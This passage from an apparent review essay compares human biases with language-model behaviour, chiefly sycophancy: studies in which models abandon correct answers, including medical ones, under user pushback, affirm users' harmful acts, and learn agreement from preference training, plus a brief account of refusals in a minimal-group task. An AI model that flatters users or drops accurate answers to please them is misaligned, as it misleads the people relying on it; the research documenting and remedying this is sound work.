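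If the anchor is random, however, σₐ² is enormous too, and anyone with even a rough idea of the answer should ignore it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used this to separate bias from reasonable use of evidence. The models estimated 50 real quantities, with anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Some prompts attributed the anchor to a reliable source and others to an unrelated random-number generator. With random anchors, the index (calculated on logarithms) was about 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B, and it was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B it was 0.95, which is hard to defend as a use of evidence because the prompt said the number was random.

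*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also found anchoring in most of the models it tested, often at or above the human range of 0.4 to 0.6. The effect was weaker in larger models and in those that reason before answering. Bose's finding of zero anchoring on known facts therefore doesn't hold for language models in general.

Averaging several estimates from the same person can improve accuracy, but as a possible remedy for anchoring in language models it gave mixed results. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index for random anchors fell to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120B. The analogy with human anchoring therefore holds in part, both for behaviour and for this remedy. The cause is still open, because an index near 1 can come from a bias or from a lack of other information.

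### Sunk costs

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. Past spending can't be recovered, so only future costs and benefits should count. In Bose's scenarios, the prompt said that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the decisions of gpt-oss-120B by less than 2 percentage points in all 12 combinations of name, content and persona. The test was easy to pass, because the prompt nearly stated the right answer.

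Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a version of a classic investment experiment. Either the model or a predecessor put $10 million into one of two company divisions. The model then learned how that division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. People invest most in a failing division when they chose it themselves. The model did the opposite. It gave a failing division $4.65 million on average if it had made the first choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. The prompts kept much of the original case, including its dates of 1967 and 1972, so familiar material alone does not make a model reproduce the familiar result.

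The model did escalate in other versions of the experiment. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was the boss and the other an adviser. In another version, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. But the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division, which gave the executive a reason to invest in it regardless of past spending, so the result is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect. When a model decides alone, then, its behaviour does not fit the analogy. The result from discussions between equals is harder to attribute to something else, and it suggests that testing one model alone can miss what happens in a team.

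### Refusals in the minimal-group task

In minimal-group experiments, people sorted by something trivial, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, still give more to members of their own group. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two such groups. Without a persona, the model refused 14.4% of the time when the prompt did not name the study and 23.8% when it did. For fictional groups formed by a coin flip, naming the study instead lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. Giving the model an agreeable or disagreeable persona brought refusals below 5% in every condition.

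When the model did answer under the study's name, it showed modest favouritism without a persona or with the agreeable one. Its own group's advantage was 21–25% of the points with the painters and 13–15% with the coin flip, compared with about 35% in people. But these answers may not be typical of the ones the model withheld, and the share withheld varies between conditions, so a comparison between conditions partly reflects which answers were withheld. Bose nearly missed this problem because the analysis program didn't recognise refusals with curly apostrophes and counted them as formatting errors.

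Two further experiments failed for other reasons. One tested the tendency to return favours, but the agreeable persona always complied with a request and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not they had received a favour. The other tested people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. The "others" were further samples from the same model, which mostly agreed with each other, so the model appeared to underestimate how many shared its preferences.

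### How far Bose's results reach

Bose, an independent researcher working alone, tested four of the five main effects only on gpt-oss-120B. For each effect, Bose used one fixed scenario or set of materials per type of content, so the larger framing effect on invented content could be due to one particular story. The persona sentences also overlap with what the experiments measure, since telling a model to value group harmony is close to telling it to agree with the group.

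Rajasekaran and Vasileiou agree with Bose in part. Their fill-in-the-blank prompts never named Asch, yet all six models moved towards plausible words. With ten other participants, GPT-6 Sol switched almost entirely from a "breathtaking" view to a "spectacular" one, but never to an "obstructed" one. This does not look like a model acting out Asch's experiment, where the majority was clearly wrong. Bose's 0% therefore applies to obvious questions and cannot show that models ignore majorities in general. The smaller models that Bellina and colleagues tested yielded to the majority even on obvious questions, and those prompts did not name Asch either.

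*The PIMMUR Principles* supports Bose more directly. It re-ran five published simulations after removing leading instructions or disguising the purpose. One tested the theory that friendships settle into balanced patterns, in which the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the relationships were spelled out, agents cited the theory by name in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the groups of three ended up balanced. This fell to 34.4% when agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, their profiles were more varied and the purpose was disguised. Letting them converse made little difference on its own.

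The model also conformed to the majority less often when the others' opinions were presented in a discussion instead of a tally. That change disguised the experiment, but it also made the majority harder to see, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the model recognising the experiment. In the simulation of how social networks grow, the main pattern remained when the experiment was disguised.

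### What a named result is worth

A user who asks for help with a budget does not mention a sunk cost experiment. If an effect depends on the prompt naming the experiment, it is weak evidence of how the model will behave in deployment, even if its size closely matches the human figure. The relevant figures are therefore those from prompts that do not name the experiment, and on these the analogy with gpt-oss-120B fails at the level of behaviour for both framing and conformity on obvious questions. Leaving out the name is only a partial safeguard, because models recognised many experiments from the set-up alone.

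Recognising a test can also hide a tendency that a model has. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that recent commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier models made on classic tests of reasoning. It cites evidence that models often solve the standard versions by matching familiar wording, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well on a new problem. Whether or not a model shows a human-like effect, the result is more convincing when the test material is new.

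Another approach is to use a model whose training text predates the experiment. The model *talkie 13b*, from talkie-lm, was trained only on English text written before 1931, two decades before Asch began, and has a modern counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training computation. If both conformed equally on Asch's task, knowledge of his results could not be the reason. It would be best to compare the two base models, because the developers used a language model as a judge when they trained *talkie 13b* to follow instructions, and that judge's training data may well have included Asch's work.

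## Giving up an answer when one user disagrees

Language models sometimes drop a correct answer just because the user doubts it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "Are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The rate varies a lot with the models and the wording. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4–11% of answers, while a false claim from the user changed 15–34%.

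Researchers usually call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The name implies that the model defers to the user, which is closer to what psychologists call normative influence, or conforming to gain approval. A model may also switch because it was never sure of its answer, so that even an objection with no argument behind it gives some reason to reconsider. That could be informational influence, or treating another person's view as evidence.

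Deference to the user and low confidence in the original answer can both contribute to the same switch. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly a model favors its answer over an alternative with how far the user's remark shifts it toward the alternative. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 90% and the alternative 5%, a lead of 18 to 1. A remark that makes the alternative ten times as likely relative to the answer cuts the lead to 1.8 to 1, and the model keeps its answer. With probabilities of 60% and 30%, the lead would have been only 2 to 1, and the same remark would have made the model switch. Counting switches therefore can't show whether a model defers a lot or just had little confidence.

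### Measuring doubt before the pushback

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how uncertain a model was before anyone questioned its answer. Their method, MUSE, starts by asking the model the same multiple-choice question many times. They used 100 samples for six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, and 50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The spread of the answers gives the entropy:

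H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of samples in which the model chose a particular option, and the sum runs over all the options it chose. If it chose A in 80 of 100 samples and B in 20, then

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its answers evenly over four options has an entropy of 2 bits.

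To test pushback, the researchers first had each model choose among four options, one of them correct. They then presented a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to make a final choice between it and its first answer. They counted every switch, even when the first answer was wrong. The questions came from difficult tests in medicine, economics and business, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

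| Questions | Average of seven models, certain (H = 0) | Average of seven models, uncertain (H > 0) | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

In every subject, the models on average switched more often when they were uncertain, but the size of the difference depended on the model. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when certain and 77% when uncertain. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B switched about 5% of the time whether it was certain or uncertain.

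Guo and colleagues call switches at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute them to preference training. That label is too strong for their main results. The prompt was only a request to consider another option, so it gave the model no user belief to defer to. A model can also be certain that A is better than B, C and D and still give E some weight.

A further test supports the second point. The researchers ranked the wrong options by how often the model had chosen them, then used either the most or the least frequently chosen one as the new option. The model switched more often when the new option was the one it had chosen most, even at zero entropy. Some of the switching that looks like deference may be a response to the new option itself.

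Models also generally switched to the proposed option more often when the user said they believed it was correct, and more often still when the user attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. On economics questions, these endorsements made Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model switch more often even when the models were certain. For GPT-5.4, the endorsements changed only how switching rose with uncertainty, which is how a reasonable listener might treat an expert.

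### The model's own answer, shown or hidden

Researchers can delete a language model's first answer from the conversation and study how it responds to advice without it. This is hard to do with people, who remember what they have just said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked the model which of two numbers was a city's latitude and recorded its probability for each. In a second turn, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They also gave it advice, supposedly from another language model, and stated that model's accuracy. They had invented the adviser, so they could choose both the advice and the accuracy.

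When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, so seeing an answer wasn't enough to produce it. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their own answers more often when those answers were visible.

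This half of the result resembles what psychologists have found in people. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants first made a two-way choice about the direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their earlier choice. One explanation is that people treat their own decisions as evidence, which saves them from keeping every alternative in mind.

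The other half of the result concerns how much weight the model gave to contrary advice. Let p be its confidence in its own answer and r the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that an ideal reasoner would have left:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the ideal reasoner's confidence falls to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so it keeps its answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden, disagreeing advice lowered its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. In this example, a drop that large would lower its confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times the ideal amount.

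By the same formula, an ideal reasoner should switch only when p is less than r. Gemma, with its answer hidden, switched more than half the time at much higher levels of confidence, up to a threshold of 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60% and 0.96 for one with 70%. On a question with two possible answers, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have had no effect.

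Gemma gave extra weight to information that contradicted its answer, whereas people tend to seek out and give extra weight to information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training may have made models too deferential, but the advice in their experiment came from another model, so the overreaction occurred even without a user to please.

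In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people conformed much less if they had first written down their own answer. Gemma was likewise more likely to keep its answer when it could see it, but it still usually corrected obvious mistakes. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one, it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

However, models don't always keep an earlier answer that they can see. Yao and colleagues tested post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Placing "I think the answer is X" before the question changed 12–52% of correct answers, while using it as a reply to an answer the model had already given changed 61–100%.

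### Room to think and repeated pushback

Reconsidering an answer can also improve it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told four small open models that their answer didn't seem right, asked if they were sure, and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (words or word fragments), its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. At the higher limit, the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, up from 12.3%, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%.

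Whether pushback helps overall depends on how many answers there are to fix. If a is the accuracy before the pushback, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, a was 0.66, so the gain was 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 ≈ 0.057. The gain disappears once a reaches c/(c + k), or about 0.76. A model that is nearly always right can gain little from being doubted, even if it is good at spotting its own mistakes.

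Other studies found that pushback does more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models gave up about 42% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5–14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that challenges that give no reasons make models abandon correct answers without leading them to fix wrong ones. Reply length may be one reason these results differ from Lee's.

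Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested repeated objections in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*. They challenged ten models' answers to medical questions four times, starting with mild confusion and ending with open distrust of AI. On questions about research abstracts, where the answer was yes, no or maybe, GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its incorrect ones. The other OpenAI models were also more likely to give up correct answers than incorrect ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to give up incorrect ones.

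The Google and OpenAI models kept their open-ended diagnoses far more often than these yes-or-no answers. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, kept 81.3% of its diagnoses through all four rounds but only 49.7% of its answers about abstracts. Kim and colleagues regard diagnosis as the more ambiguous task, which would make this the reverse of the human tendency to conform more on harder questions. But the questions about abstracts were not easy, since the models initially got only 40–75% of them right. Moving from "yes" to "maybe" is also a smaller step than contradicting a diagnosis.

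Models trained to reason at length mostly do better. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged correct answers from nine such models over eight rounds. GPT-5.1 was right in 98.9% of the later rounds on average, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. Claude 4.5 was an exception, scoring below GPT-4o at 86.3%. Many of the models that abandoned a correct answer later returned to it.

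In Li and colleagues' study, models generally switched answers most often when the user named a specific wrong answer, and least often when the user claimed to be an expert. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that expertise increased switching. But the experts in Guo's study were third parties who endorsed a particular option, while Li's expert was the user, who only called the answer inaccurate. A model may have less reason to believe users who vouch for themselves.

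A model's response to the first pushback doesn't reliably predict its response to later pushback. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), Nemotron 3 Super was the least likely of four models to give way at first, but the most likely to give a worse answer after a further counter-argument.

### One user and a group

If yielding to a user and yielding to a majority have the same cause, models prone to one should be prone to the other. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 models with about 3,000 questions. They measured how often each model accepted a wrong answer from one authoritative user and how often it did so from three agents who agreed. The two rates rose together, with differences in one accounting for about 31% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.31, p = 0.03).

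The correlation is moderate and doesn't establish a shared cause. It could reflect how much more probable each model's answers were than the alternatives, since a model with a large gap would resist both kinds of pressure.

Zhang and Chen also recorded activations in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters just before the answer, then reduced them to two dimensions for plotting. Pressure from the user and pressure from the group moved the activations in broadly similar directions relative to a neutral prompt. Zhang and Chen conclude that the model responds to both through a shared "compliance subspace".

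This evidence is weak because both kinds of pressure add a wrong answer to the prompt, which could move the activations in a similar way even if its source had no effect on the model. Directions can also be similar by chance. Lee compared the direction for abandoning right answers with the one for correcting wrong answers and got a cosine similarity of 0.785. Randomly shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9, and Lee withdrew the result.

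Zhang and Chen then predicted whether a model would yield or resist, using the right answer's initial lead over the wrong one and how much the pressure raised the wrong answer's score. A straight line separated the two outcomes with 73–90% accuracy. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because if the right answer's score stays the same, the wrong answer must win once its score rises by more than that lead.

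InternLM3-8B almost never gave up its answer when its confidence was high. Qwen2.5-7B, even when almost certain of the right answer, gave it up more than 60% of the time under pressure from an insistent group, though it did so less often with a single user.

### When the model is certain

Asch's participants almost never misjudged the lines when alone, so uncertainty about the lines could hardly explain why they yielded. The closest comparison is with questions on which a model has little doubt. Lee found that, even when allowed to reason, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 11–13% of the correct answers they had given with at least 90% confidence.

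Yao and colleagues divided each model's correct answers into five groups by how far the answer led the alternatives. When the user suggested another answer after the model had replied, post-trained versions of OLMo-2 gave up every answer in the group with the largest lead, and the released versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave up nearly all of theirs. Only Qwen2.5 behaved as the uncertainty account predicts, giving up almost all of its least firm answers but about a quarter of its firmest. The models were small, and Yao and colleagues read each answer from a single letter, but the result shows that a model can give up an answer without being in doubt. Base models largely kept their answers when the user objected without suggesting another, so post-training appears to contribute to the yielding.

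When models still give up an answer, they may not be deferring to the user in particular. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, a false claim about a question they could answer correctly. The claim influenced the models more when it came from an expert or a textbook than when it was the user's own belief. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. But the user had slightly more influence than a friend or stranger with no credentials.

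Remedies that make a model defer less to users can also make it less responsive to credible sources. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestions only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources less often, at 27% compared with 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. System prompts that warned models only about deferring to users made them less responsive to reliable sources too. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then yielded less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources.

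Some current models hardly defer to users in conversation. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how much the belief a model expresses shifts with the user's apparent belief when the user offers no new evidence. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored close to 0 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28, the highest of the flagship models. When the user assigned a task that took a doubtful claim for granted, every model deferred more, and Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19.

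Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree in order to please the user by varying who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it, and in both cases that only factual accuracy counted. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. Deutsch and Gerard's participants, by contrast, conformed somewhat less when they answered anonymously.

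The comparison with Asch therefore holds best for uncertainty, which makes most models, like people, more likely to yield. Models that yield even when certain behave like Asch's subjects, but the evidence so far does not link this to a wish for the user's approval. However, smaller models conformed more to a group when told that its members would see their answers, so an audience may matter more when the model has not been told that only accuracy counts.

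## The wish for approval in people and the reward for agreement in training

People who yield to win approval usually have something to lose. In 1951 the psychologist Stanley Schachter planted a confederate in discussion clubs to disagree with everyone else throughout a meeting. The members liked him less than they liked confederates who agreed with them. Rejection does more harm when people will meet again, because a colleague or a relative can hold a grudge.

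No group can shun a language model, and without a memory feature the model retains nothing about a user from one conversation to the next. The leading explanation of its sycophancy is that human judges preferred agreeable answers and training rewarded the model for giving them. This explanation depends on the judges' wish to hear agreement and doesn't require the model to want anything.

### How training can reward agreement

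Preference training typically has three steps:

1. Judges see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that differences in score predict the judges' choices. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, is P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning.
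3. An algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as.

A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

Suppose judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The gap in reward is then

r_a − r_b = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from a standard formula for the model that best balances reward against the penalty. If k is the strength of the penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^((r_a − r_b)/k). With k = 0.1, that is

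(0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58

A model that initially agreed half the time would end up agreeing about 98% of the time, although the judges preferred agreement only 60% of the time. With k = 1, it would match the judges' 60%. A model that initially agreed in only 1 of 1,000 answers would end up agreeing in about 5% of them. The calculation assumes ideal training and gives all agreeing answers the same score.

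The same arithmetic would make a model more truthful if judges preferred corrections, so the result depends on which they prefer for a given question. For each of many prompts, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia collected 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

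### What judges prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first strong evidence about the judges. They also found sycophancy in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For example, the assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged.

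Sharma and colleagues then took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the judges had chosen. Its influence was still modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The judges also favoured truthful answers.

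Another test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These judges were not the users who held the beliefs, so they had no personal stake in hearing agreement. Some of the reward for sycophancy may therefore come from judges who cannot tell that an answer is wrong.

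*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices. Excluding ties, judges chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% is close to the 60% in the example, but ties were the most common result, and much of the preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right.

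When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the results differed between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer's win rate was 23 percentage points higher than its loss rate. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the misconception. The difference between the datasets is consistent with this conjecture, but their questions and instructions also differ.

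In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the company admitted focusing too heavily on short-term user feedback in training. That explanation fits the reward account, but it is an after-the-fact diagnosis, not a comparison of two models that differed only in their feedback.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues made such a comparison on a small scale, with an AI judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that favoured the value and one with a judge that favoured its opposite. The instructions for social harmony, written by another model, rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. After training, the copies rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of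 cases on average, against 36.9% for the others, and the rate was higher for the value in all 20 pairs. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. With randomly chosen values, the rate was sometimes higher for the value and sometimes higher for its opposite. Changing the reward can therefore change sycophancy, though here the average difference was only 3 percentage points.

### Saving face

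In everyday life, agreement often has more to do with a person's self-image than with the facts. In 1955 the sociologist Erving Goffman described how people in conversation protect "face", the favourable image each presents of themselves. They overlook one another's slips and soften their criticism, and they expect the same in return.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, their term for models excessively affirming users' actions, perspectives and self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model contradicts the user while flattering them. A test that only counts agreement with the user's claims would miss this flattery.

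Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The Decoder reports that the individual models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, so the 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, with rates ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. When users described harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

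The gap between models and people is hard to interpret, partly because the rates leave out replies that took no explicit position. For the median model, only 885 of 3,027 replies to the advice questions counted. The human replies were also an unusual sample. The 2025 preprint of the same paper explains that they came from top-voted Reddit answers and advice columnists. Their writers had no relationship with the person asking, and friends might well have been gentler.

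Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, even though the replies made them less willing to repair a conflict. If developers train on such ratings, they reward models for protecting users' self-image.

An assistant that remembers its user is the closest counterpart to a lasting relationship. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, each written for a particular invented user. A one-paragraph profile of that user, placed just before the message, increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else had little effect. The result resembles the human pattern, but a profile does not create a relationship that the model could lose, and it may work simply by giving the model information about what the user would like to hear.

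### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training does not seem to be the only cause of sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2 at the start of its reinforcement learning. Researchers can now examine the earlier stages directly, because a few developers publish their models from each stage of training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three such model families in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example dialogues, and after preference training.

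| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 66 → 53 → 48 | 78 → 61 → 64 | 59 → 51 → 45 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71 → 92 → 92 | 72 → 80 → 82 | 72 → 85 → 92 |
| Social sycophancy | 41 → 77 → 74 | 53 → 84 → 88 | 48 → 75 → 74 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Social sycophancy rose mainly during fine-tuning. Preference training may still have contributed indirectly, because other preference-trained models wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning dialogues.

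The base models tested by Yang and colleagues gave up most of their correct answers, whereas those tested by Yao and colleagues largely kept theirs. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' rebuttals included arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason.

Yao and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. The first is deferring to a claim included in the question. Base models already do this, and they defer more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Their post-trained versions nearly always kept that order. The second behaviour, dropping a stated answer after a bare objection, appeared with fine-tuning. Preference training then made it less common in Tülu 3 and more common in OLMo 2.

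Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 stages of training. They used short moral stories, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend, wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and then had the user disagree. Most models gave in to the user even before post-training, which then raised or lowered how often they did so by a median of 11 percentage points.

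However, pretraining can include text that resembles post-training data. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, after the developers added instruction data to the later part of pretraining.

Post-training had a clearer influence on which stories a model yielded on. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of stories on which Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. A list made from its own preference-training stage was 90% correct. A list made from a different model with the same base was 50% correct, so tests of one model do not reliably predict which stories a related model will yield on.

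In at least one case, preference training made a model much more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 7B gave up 12% of its correct answers after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. The training pairs contained no explicit examples of this behaviour. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

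Which model wrote each answer explains more. In about half the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give way to users, and training a model to prefer its answers seems to have passed on this tendency. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, the trained model gave way only 0.6% of the time.

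Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if no judge favours agreement. Judges' preference for agreement does explain part of the effect, so the analogy with human approval-seeking partly holds as an account of the cause. None of these results requires the model to have anything like a fear of rejection.

### Remedies

People resist a group more easily when they have an ally or can answer in private, and both conditions also reduce conformity in many models. But with a single user, hiding the answer made little difference in the test by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. The reward account predicts this, because training has already changed the weights and hiding the answer does not undo that. A natural next test would be whether an ally helps a model resist a single user.

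On the reward account, changing what training rewards should reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tried a simple version of this by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the reward model scored. Answers selected with this altered reward model were less sycophantic than those selected with the original. In another test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and kept the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the answers chosen by the original reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by a judge that always preferred the truth.

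Training can also deduct points for agreeing with a false belief. In the worked example, a deduction of 0.41 would cancel the judges' lean toward agreement and keep the odds even. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that the right deduction stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

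Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3 by removing suspicious examples. They deleted up to 60,000 of about 260,000 preference pairs, choosing those that best matched the change in the model's activations, but sycophancy hardly fell. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers did reduce it, but would also train the model to imitate a much weaker one in other respects. Drawing answers from many models is more practical. Training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from a pool of 23 models raised sycophancy less than half as much.

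Developers can also try to reduce sycophancy by steering the model's activations, without changing its training. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations for agreeing and disagreeing answers, then subtracted it while the models replied to 20 prompts that expressed misguided beliefs. On a 100-point scale, sycophancy fell from 27 to 16 in OLMo 3. It fell by 5 or 6 points in the other two models, which could be chance. The replies remained coherent, but the test didn't measure whether the steered models would still agree with users who were right, because every belief in it was misguided.

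## Invented reasons in split-brain patients and in models' stated reasoning

When a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, the model may explain the answer without mentioning the hint. People confabulate too, giving false reasons that they believe. The best-known examples come from epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain.

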